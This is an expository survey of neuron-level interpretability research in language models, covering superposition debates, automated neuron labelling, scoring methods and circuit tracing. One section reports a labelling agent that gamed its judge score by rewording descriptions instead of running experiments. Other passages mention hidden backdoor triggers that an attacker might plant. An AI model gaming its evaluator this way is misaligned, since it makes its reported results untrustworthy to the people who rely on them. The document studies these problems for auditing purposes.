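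The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper Cammarata co-wrote, before he had watched neurons develop over training. He has since done so, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original, flawed architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They were growing too far into neighbouring territory rather than picking up concepts at random.

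Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, two concepts share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere, which means the pairing is no help in understanding either. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's newer concepts are offshoots of its earlier ones, so the concepts are related and the link between them should be visible at some point in training. Researchers can check this on any model whose developer saved copies during training. An outside auditor who has only the final weights has to guess the history, which is risky because a few plausible steps can connect almost any two ideas.

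Ruling out superposition would not by itself make neurons readable, either. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways a neuron can have unrelated meanings without superposition. In one, the model has enough neurons for all its concepts but doesn't give each concept its own neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere and there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both concepts. The four-input neuron that Bricken and colleagues described is another case. The case for neurons in language models therefore has to rest on evidence from those neurons.

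### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's team has done this for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In audits he calls preliminary, they estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have related minor uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

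The result counts poles, which makes it look better than a count of whole neurons would. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. If poles were independent of each other, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and many of those would have two different jobs in all. Counting poles is well justified because the gate and the sign make a neuron's two poles work quite differently, but readers could easily take "90%" to mean that 90% of neurons have one job. The 2–4% of poles that nobody can yet explain is also a large number in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so between 65,000 and 131,000 poles remain unexplained.

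Cammarata explains in a footnote how much the figures depend on the cutoffs one chooses, mainly on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages, to steam engines and to other technologies of the period. Whether such a neuron represents one thing or several depends on the threshold and on how broadly one defines a single thing. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related meanings and seldom makes an interpretable neuron uninterpretable. Counting only strong activations, he finds that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are fairly small.

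Researchers also disagree about how to define a "strong" activation. Many take a percentile, such as the top 1% of a neuron's activations. But if a neuron truly fires on only one token in 10,000, its top 1% will be almost entirely weak background values, and the neuron will look incoherent. A cutoff at half the neuron's maximum would keep only the real firings. Cammarata prefers to trust each neuron's natural range and is wary of applying one standard to all of them. That is reasonable for research, but it leaves more to the auditor's judgement.

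Tools can also make a neuron's behavior look more unrelated than it is. Cammarata's own tool listed some "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron, but inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the text before each firing.

All this makes it hard to compare the 90% with the poor figures from 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied a far simpler model and counted weak activations as well as strong ones, so both results could be right. They would conflict only if a neuron's weak activations matter much to the model, and Goodfire's companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, is evidence that on average they don't. Cammarata puts little weight on the 90%. He cut it from a draft, then restored it when early reviewers felt lost without a number.

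*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a January paper from outside Goodfire, had already reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Sparsity was one of the main attractions of learned features, because an explanation with fewer parts is easier to follow. If neurons are equally sparse, using a learned dictionary needs another justification. A small set of neurons could still be hard to describe, so this result supports only part of Cammarata's case.

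### Reading a neuron by its output

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by asking what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap, in research that Shone did as an Anthropic Fellow, also asked what it contributes when it fires. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they describe a neuron as "a context-gated steering vector" because its output vector is fixed and the context changes only the amount and sign of what it adds. They put the vector into words with the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction into the tokens it makes the model more disposed to produce. They then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to a different layer.

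Shone and Dunlap took up three objections that had led researchers away from studying single neurons. One is that a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs. If a neuron stored two unrelated concepts, its output vector would have to be a mixture of both. A neuron that stored "cat" and "car", for example, would add a little "car" whenever it fired for a cat, and other neurons would have to cancel that out. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

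Looking only at a neuron's inputs can hide what it does. The automated description of the texts that activate the "John" neuron doesn't mention the name, so an auditor who relied on it would miss the neuron's function.

The 1% is not comparable with Cammarata's 2–4%, because it is a share of sampled cases in which a neuron added something, while his is a share of poles that nobody understands. The 1% also depends on the lens. If part of an output vector matters to later layers but doesn't correspond to any word, the lens could miss it, and the neuron would look simpler than it is.

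Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is plausible because every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the same stream. The finding addresses a further objection, that concepts seem to change form from layer to layer. If they did, the same output vector could mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20, and researchers would need a new translation for each layer. A roughly stable meaning makes it easier to compare neurons across a whole model, though the translation may fail in some layers.

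The last objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The study partly agrees. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so there is generally no single neuron for a fact to find and delete. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that models recall facts along several paths that people can interpret. For security, this means that someone checking whether a model knows how to make a dangerous substance would have to look for a group of related neurons, and switching off the most obvious one would probably leave the knowledge in place.

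### Crowding in the stream

If neurons are this clean, where do all the concepts go? Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that typical models compress concepts into overlapping directions, but only in the residual stream. She limits the claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity has no reason to compress anything.

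Linsefors's main argument is that having superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Qwen3-8B's stream has 4,096 numbers per token. Two random directions in a space that large have a dot product of about 0.016, so one active concept barely disturbs the reading of another. The disturbances partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of active concepts. With 100 others active at full strength it is about 0.16, and with 1,000 it is about 0.49. A neuron can filter out an error of 0.16 by firing only when its input is well above that, but an error of 0.49 is much harder to tell from a real signal. If the neurons were in superposition too, they would add more errors at every layer. She thinks that building in some form of error correction probably wouldn't be worth it.

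A model also has to compress information far more in the residual stream than in its neurons, because all the layers share the stream. Qwen3-8B has 108 neurons for every dimension of its stream.

Her remaining reason is empirical. Goodfire used VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, and found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If neurons were storing extra mechanisms in superposition, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons. This is fairly weak evidence, because decomposition methods can miss rare items, as the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet did.

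Linsefors also discusses how a model could know more facts than it has neurons. The work on fact recall suggests one possible answer, which is that each fact uses a group of neurons. 1,000 neurons can form about 166 million different groups of three. Many of these groups overlap, so this could also be called superposition. But for someone trying to read the model, the name matters less than whether each neuron in the group is related to the fact. Linsefors doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

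Some researchers at Anthropic do not share the new optimism about neurons. Turner and colleagues, writing in August 2026, hold that each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. This could be consistent with what Shone and Dunlap found, because a neuron could add a single concept to the residual stream and later components could use it for several purposes. Testing this would require tracing how later components use the neuron's output.

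### A labelled model and an understood one

The essay had an enthusiastic reception, and one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. *Media Monitor* reports that several prominent researchers disagreed. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

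"Hunch" is a bit harsh for the work on InceptionV1, which includes a controlled experiment. It fits the work on language models better, because the essay's headline figure there came from preliminary audits with adjustable thresholds. Potts's other point is harder to answer, because it would hold even if every percentage in the essay were correct.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% refer to different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of poles that people can describe, while Hilton's is the share of the model's inner workings that people understand. Accurate labels for neurons could still leave nearly all of those workings unexplained. In Qwen3-32B, any neuron can influence any neuron in a later layer through the stream, which makes about 1.3 trillion possible direct connections, not counting the attention heads that move information between tokens. Hilton's figure is more an illustration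 than a measurement, because there is no agreed unit for "inner workings", but the problem is still large.

Turner and colleagues explain why it is difficult to work out from the labels and weights which connections matter. The strength of a connection depends on how far one component's output points along another's input, and in a crowded stream those directions overlap by accident. A component for Hebrew grammar may therefore have a strong connection to one for the Golden Gate Bridge, though the two are never active together. They call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had found that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. The same problem would arise between perfectly clean neurons, and a person reading the weights would see what looks like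 a mechanism where there is none.

Small errors in the labels also add up. If an explanation of one answer involves 20 neurons, and each label independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 12%. If each label has a 97% chance of being right, that figure rises to about 54%.

The number of neurons involved can be much larger than 20. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fits the idea that they are cleaner. But the number still rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Explaining one answer may take far fewer, since the test requires nearly all of the model's predictions to survive. Still, the trend gives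 some reason to doubt that frontier models will be easier to follow than small ones.

Another worry is that a label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold on a jailbreak, on gibberish, or on a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, people want to interpret models largely to anticipate bad behaviour in situations nobody has seen. The post suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Goodfire's work would be much more useful for security if it passed that test on malicious prompts, where errors do the most harm.

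Cammarata has conceded some of this, telling *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much readable neurons help researchers understand the model as a whole.

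Even the modest claim that most neurons can be labelled accurately would, if true, be very useful to auditors. Two teams with the same weights start from the same neurons, so if they disagree about what neuron 2760 in layer 28 does, they can settle it by experiment. If they each train a dictionary on the model instead, they may get largely different features, as Paulo and Belrose found. Nobody has yet independently tested the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

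## Describing a neuron and testing the description

The chance that every label in an explanation is right depends on how researchers write and check the labels. Nobody can do either by hand for 1.6 million neurons, so other language models now do most of the writing and checking. The procedure is to find the activations that matter, group them by the neuron's function, write a description and test it. The first large attempt, in 2023, left out the grouping, and most of its descriptions were poor.

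### Explain, simulate and score

OpenAI made that attempt in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), using GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. The method had three steps.

1. Explain. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and picked the 20 on which a neuron was most active. GPT-4 read them, along with the neuron's activations, and wrote a short description.

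2. Simulate. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.

3. Score. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The team also had a more demanding test, as Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024). It put the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. It then compared this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average value:

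ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

A perfect simulation changes nothing and scores 1, while a simulation no better than the average scores 0. This score took a lot of compute to calculate, so the team mostly used the correlation, which it found was a reasonable substitute.

The project counted 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, a figure easily confused with the roughly 1,700 neurons (0.6%) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and that most of the neurons with good descriptions weren't very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models.

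In layer 10, the average neuron scored 0.147. The team also searched the same layer for directions that mix many neurons, and these averaged 0.718. The gap is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems, because the search adjusted each direction to raise that same score, which can't be done for a neuron.

Some of the failure was due to GPT-4, whose descriptions were worse than those people wrote. Stronger models wrote better descriptions. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them. Most current methods develop this approach.

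### What a high score was worth

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited a sample of OpenAI's best descriptions, covering 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. Chris Potts, who later criticized Cammarata's essay, co-wrote the paper.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. On average, the neuron fired on only 64% of them. The researchers also searched a large body of text for cases where the neuron did fire, and the description covered only 50% of those. One neuron, described as firing on days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Descriptions paired with random neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's descriptions did reflect something real about the neurons,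 but they weren't accurate enough to rely on.

OpenAI's scoring missed these errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring can expose the mistake only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Such a description would nearly always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

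The audit also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. For example, if a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the value it has for another year should change the answer to match. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions, so a person could not have used the descriptions to predict what editing a neuron would do. The descriptions could still be true. Shone and Dunlap later found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so one neuron could carry part of a concept without controlling the answer.

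Part of the problem was that ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Researchers have to decide what such a description means before they can test it, and two auditors might decide differently.

### Finding the activations that matter

In work published in November 2026, Tigges and colleagues tested three ways in which interpreting individual neurons might have failed, one at each stage of the work. The meaningful units might have been groups of neurons rather than single ones. The inputs that produced a neuron's extreme values might have had nothing in common. Or no description might have been precise enough to predict when a neuron fires.

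Tigges and colleagues began by finding which activations Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses a few experts to process each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Removing the weakest 92.2% of their activations left 320 and raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The researchers also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Later stages focus on these strong activations.

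This makes the task much easier, because about 94% of a neuron's activations can be left out of the description. The loss figure is a good reason to leave them out, at least on ordinary text. But if a neuron seldom fires, even the top 3% of its activations are mostly background values.

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai published an informal replication on the forum LessWrong, covering 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

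To stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The share also fell with size in the other three dense families. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
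| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Every model family tested could do without most of its neurons on any given token, which supports the basic finding, but the exact share varies by model. Even the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, whereas Goodfire kept 7.8% of the neurons it ranked.

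Part of the gap comes from how Goodfire counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons as kept raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not hold for the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai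 has not yet run the check on that model.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by job

A neuron can fire strongly for more than one reason. Looking for a common theme in the activating texts leaves much to the reader's judgement, so Tigges and colleagues look at how the model produces and uses the activation. For a given firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the output. They call this small network a subcircuit. They then group similar subcircuits into clusters and treat each cluster as a mode, or one function of the neuron.

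One example is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally fires on "Tornado". Reading the texts it fires on would not settle whether these are two jobs, because the words look alike and Colorado has tornadoes, so it is easy to think of a connection either way. The subcircuits give better evidence. If the same earlier neurons drive both kinds of firing, perhaps because they detect similar spelling, the neuron is probably doing one job on two words. If different earlier neurons drive each kind, and different later neurons use the result, it has two jobs.

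Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a small number of important modes. The paper also includes two case studies of how the model distinguishes between a neuron's different meanings.

Clustering software will find clusters in almost anything, so a low number of modes means little without a comparison. The paper includes baselines of random directions, which each mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the low number would come from the method rather than the neurons. This risk is serious in automated work, because sparse autoencoders trained on models that have random weights, and so have learned nothing, can get description scores similar to those for trained models.

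Random directions are the right comparison for showing that neurons are special, but they help little in choosing between neurons and learned features, because an arbitrary mixture of thousands of neurons is almost certain to be hard to interpret. That choice would require running the same clustering on a good set of learned features from the same model.

### Agents that write descriptions

In OpenAI's basic method, GPT-4 read the examples that activated a neuron most strongly once and wrote a label. Goodfire used AI agents that run experiments before settling on a description. For example, an agent can start with the hypothesis that a neuron responds to Colorado, write sentences about Denver and about Utah, check which of them activate the neuron, and revise the hypothesis.

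Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system of this kind in detail. One agent searches for features related to a topic that the user names, and another explains them. The explaining agent keeps several hypotheses at once. For each, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, then runs them through the model. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures:

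- Detection: can a model with the description tell which passages activate the feature?
- Fuzzing: can it tell whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature?
- Surprisal: does the description make the activating text easier for a language model to predict?
- Embedding similarity: is the description close in meaning to the activating text, when a model turns both into lists of numbers?
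- Coherence: does a judge model find the hypothesis coherent?
- Statistical significance: is the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts larger than chance would explain?
- Effect size: how large is that difference, compared with the ordinary spread of activations?

The agent then looks at the weakest scores, revises the hypothesis and tests it again. If quite different hypotheses score about equally well, it reports all of them and marks the feature as polysemantic.

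The researchers mostly tested this on learned features from Gemma 2 models, but also on neurons in transformers trained to have few connections. One feature was originally labelled as expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. After revision, the agent recognised that the text was informal French, which the first label had missed. Another feature still had two competing labels, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research", and the agent marked it as polysemantic.

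The overall results look better than they are. A revised hypothesis ranked first for 83.3% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, 79.2% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 63.5% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini. But the agent could make up to four revisions, and the original label ranked first only if it beat all of them. If the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Comparing the original with one revision would be fairer, since chance would then give 50%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that most of the improvement came in the first round or two, which is more encouraging than the overall results.

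None of the seven measures tests what happens when someone changes the feature. The system can run such a test, but it uses the result for ranking only if the user asks. So an agent can produce a highly ranked description of when a feature is active without learning what the feature does.

### Testing the finished description

Predicting an activation for every token is slow, and researchers may have a huge number of units to check. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the largest open collection of dictionaries, which covers just two Gemma 2 models, would require tens of millions of descriptions. Detection takes less compute because the judge gives one answer per passage instead of one per token.

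In a typical test from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o mini described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Ten of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o mini was right 86.6% of the time for a model designed to have few active neurons. That was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies an accuracy of about 61% for the ordinary model.

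Goodfire's descriptions did better on its version of this test. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions separate a neuron's modes, and whether a model can use them to simulate the neuron token by token and to write text that activates it.

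The simulation is the most informative of these, because it measures whether the errors matter to the model. The researchers ablate a neuron, which does some damage to the model's predictions. They then put in the activations that the judge predicts from the description, and measure how much of the damage this undoes. They express the result as a share of a ceiling, which is the most damage that one could restore. With L for the model's loss, one can write this as:

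recovery = (L_ablated − L_simulated) / (L_ablated − L_ceiling)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model has a loss of 2.0000 and that ablating the neuron raises it to 2.0120. Suppose also that the best possible simulation lowers the loss only to 2.0020, perhaps because the test simulates only strong activations and leaves out the weak ones. The restorable damage is then 0.0100. If activations simulated from the description lower the loss to 2.0047, they undo 0.0073 of that damage, so the recovery is 73%.

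That is the figure Goodfire reports for strong activations. In the invented example, though, the ablation did 0.0120 of damage in total, and the description undid only 61% of it. For the same recovery, a lower ceiling gives a higher percentage. Recovery can also be negative, because a bad simulation can do more harm than switching the neuron off. An average of 73% could therefore come from nine neurons at 85% and one at −35%, and someone using the descriptions would want to know which neuron scored −35%.

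Even so, this is a large improvement on the methods of 2023. OpenAI's researchers had a test of this kind then, but they relied mostly on correlation, and a description can correlate well with a neuron's activity while missing the firings that matter most.

In the last test, a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do by luck, and it guards against descriptions that merely summarise a few examples. But it tests only whether the description contains something that activates the neuron. A model told that the Colorado neuron detects Colorado could pass without discovering the "Tornado" mode. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this work, warns of a similar problem when descriptions are tested with generated text. Given only the description "stop", a model might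 write only examples with "don't stop" and never try "won't stop".

### How a description can pass and still be wrong

The 95% accuracy depends on comparing text that makes a neuron fire with random text. If the Colorado neuron were described as "US states", the judge would still get nearly all the random passages right, because they seldom mention any state, and the mistake would go unnoticed. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would reveal it. EleutherAI makes the same point about learned features, and adds that the problem becomes more serious as features become more specific. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's matched prompts are a better design, but the agent that proposes the hypothesis also writes the prompts, so it may miss the cases that would refute its hypothesis.

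A description can also be too narrow. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for rules that describe when a sparse autoencoder's units fire. It found a rule for 79% of a random sample of units, but only 26% passed a test on new data. A rule usually captured just the core of what a unit responds to.

Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research programme, examined such failures by hand. They read the descriptions that EleutherAI's Delphi, a widely used tool, had produced for the first 50 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Nineteen of the 50 descriptions failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and two were false. One of the false ones was that a feature detects short pieces of words, when it detects tokens ending in "u". Three were correct but nearly unusable, including one that used 89 words for what the researchers could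 say in 14.

The remaining seven described what activates the feature, although its main role was to influence the next token. The automated description of the "John" neuron had a similar problem. Even extensive study of the activating texts may not fix this. Someone has to check which tokens the unit makes more likely, or change its activation and see what the model writes.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, a method that reads a neuron's weights directly, without running the model on any text. It compares the weights with every token in the vocabulary and measures kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. A neuron that strongly matches "John" and "Johnny" and hardly anything else would have high kurtosis. The method then searches for rotations of the weights that raise the kurtosis, which separates a neuron with several meanings into several directions,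 each linked to a small group of tokens.

This also avoids the dependence on datasets that misled researchers studying BERT. An agent that starts from web pages could describe a neuron quite differently from one that starts from computer code, but ROTATE doesn't require choosing a dataset. However, weights show what a neuron could contribute, not when it does so, and some neurons may have functions that don't correspond to particular words. It makes sense to use both kinds of evidence and look more closely at neurons for which they conflict.

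The concern that testingthewaters raised about unfamiliar situations also applies to the 95% figure. Goodfire could check whether it does fairly easily by repeating its tests on malicious prompts that the agents had not seen.

Rare modes are harder to detect because they barely affect averages. If one in 200 of the Colorado neuron's strong firings were for "Tornado", a description that mentions only Colorado would still be correct for 99.5% of them. A test with ten active passages, like the one in *Sparse Transformer*, would miss the second mode about 95% of the time. A tester would need about 600 active passages to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

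In *DUNE* (2026), a neuron in a small Gemma 3 model responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scored 0.93. DUNE's method split this neuron into 24 subunits, and those the researchers examined had more specific patterns. The description of another neuron, which responds to web styling and conversational prose, scored only 0.64. A low score can therefore be a useful warning that a neuron responds to a mixture, but a high score is less useful as reassurance that it doesn't.

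Goodfire's modes should help, because an agent given the "Tornado" cluster can describe and test it separately. But they help only if the clustering includes some of the rare firings. An attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in a model would presumably choose a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary text, so sampling more ordinary text would be an inefficient way to find it.

### When agents learn to please the scorer

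Parkhamchuk and Payne built their own agent to try to fix the failures they had found. It could write test sentences, including ones meant to refute its current hypothesis, and could steer the model to see what a feature does. It averaged 81.6% on 27 features, slightly below the 83.8% for Delphi, which does no experiments. The researchers also asked interpretability experts to write descriptions and gave them tools to test prompts and steer the model. The experts scored 67.6% and wrote the best description for just one feature.

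The experts' descriptions were probably no worse than Delphi's, even when they scored lower. One expert wrote that a feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Using this description, the judge model picked out the right passages only 59% of the time. Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. For another feature, the expert correctly identified that it anticipates a word related to applications. This description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

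Parkhamchuk and Payne take these results as weak evidence that many learned features have no clean description, and that this limits every method. That may be partly right, since scores were lower for features that respond to a wide range of tokens. But the examples fit at least as well with the explanation that the judge has trouble applying a description with qualifications, even when the qualifications are true.

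The agent's behaviour supports this second explanation. It seldom used steering, which would have helped with features that influence the output, because the findings didn't raise its score. In one run, it reworded a description 45 times to gain two percentage points and ran no further experiments. As the researchers adjusted its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. A simple program that tried several styles and kept the one with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi.

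Any group that produces millions of descriptions, including Goodfire, faces this problem. Withholding some tests from the agent that writes the descriptions would partly address it. Recovery after ablation is a good test to withhold, because wording that a judge rates highly improves the recovery score only if it also leads to better predictions of the activations.

Thorough testing also costs money. Parkhamchuk and Payne spent between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. At that rate, describing all 3.3 million neuron poles in Qwen3-32B would cost between $1.3 million and $5.6 million. A large developer could afford this for an important model, but few outside auditors could, and they would have to pay again for each new model. They could save a lot by describing only the neurons active in the behaviour they want to investigate.

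Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, proposes judging an explanation instead by whether it helps an expert notice when the model is wrong. In its example, a medical model attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common in the patient's age group. Given this explanation, a doctor who knows that the patient belongs to a group in which the condition appears differently could spot the mistake. The description "words related to medicine" might pass a detection test, but it wouldn't help the doctor.

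Barez's measure would be slower and more expensive than asking a judge model, and he presents it as a plan, without results. Some evidence already suggests that neuron descriptions are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap used them, along with other information, to choose neurons that detect harmful text better than a keyword search does. An experiment similar to Barez's proposal could give two groups of auditors the same model with a known fault, but give neuron descriptions to only one group. If that group found the fault no more often than the other, a higher detection score would not justify using the descriptions in an audit.

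## Tracing how an answer is computed

Even a perfect description of the Colorado neuron doesn't show what it contributed to a particular answer. To learn that, researchers have to find the components that affected the answer and work out how those components affected one another. They call such a set of connected components a circuit. They can now draw a circuit for a single word of a commercial model's output, but it covers only part of the computation, and how good it looks depends a lot on how they test it.

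### Estimating a component's effect

Activation patching, the experiment that turns "Paris" into "Rome", works for any component and any suitable pair of prompts. Let x be "the capital of France is" and x′ be "the capital of Italy is". The researcher also chooses a measure m of the model's answer, usually its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on x and record m.
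2. Run it on x′ and record the component's activation, v(x′).
3. Run it on x again with that activation fixed at v(x′), and record m again.

The component's effect is the drop in m:

effect = m(x) − m(x, with v set to v(x′))

This needs a separate run for every component. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons, and far more connections between them, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, could run the exact procedure only on their smaller models. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates every effect at once. It uses the gradient ∂m/∂v, which is how much m changes for a tiny change in v, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all components:

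estimated effect = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

If a neuron's activation is 3 on the French prompt and 1 on the Italian one, and the gradient is 0.4, its estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8.

The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with v, and it can be badly wrong when it doesn't. Suppose m = 4σ(v), where σ is the S-shaped function inside SiLU, and v falls from 6 to 0. The true effect is 3.99 − 2 = 1.99. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of about 0.01, so the estimate is only 0.06. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient at several points between the two values. With ten points, the estimate rises to about 1.69, but this takes ten backward passes instead of one.

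Arora and colleagues used a correction called RelP. For a given prompt, it treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number. With SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), for example, it holds σ(z) at its value on that prompt. RelP requires only one backward pass, so it takes less computation than integrated gradients, and it produced better circuits in almost all of their tests.

To find a connection between two neurons, researchers can use the same formulas with the later neuron's activation in place of m.

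### A replacement model

Anthropic's best-known circuits consist of learned features rather than neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Replacing the model's MLP neurons with these features produces what the researchers call a replacement model.

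The replacement is a rough copy, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. The team also built one for a smaller, 18-layer model. It chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

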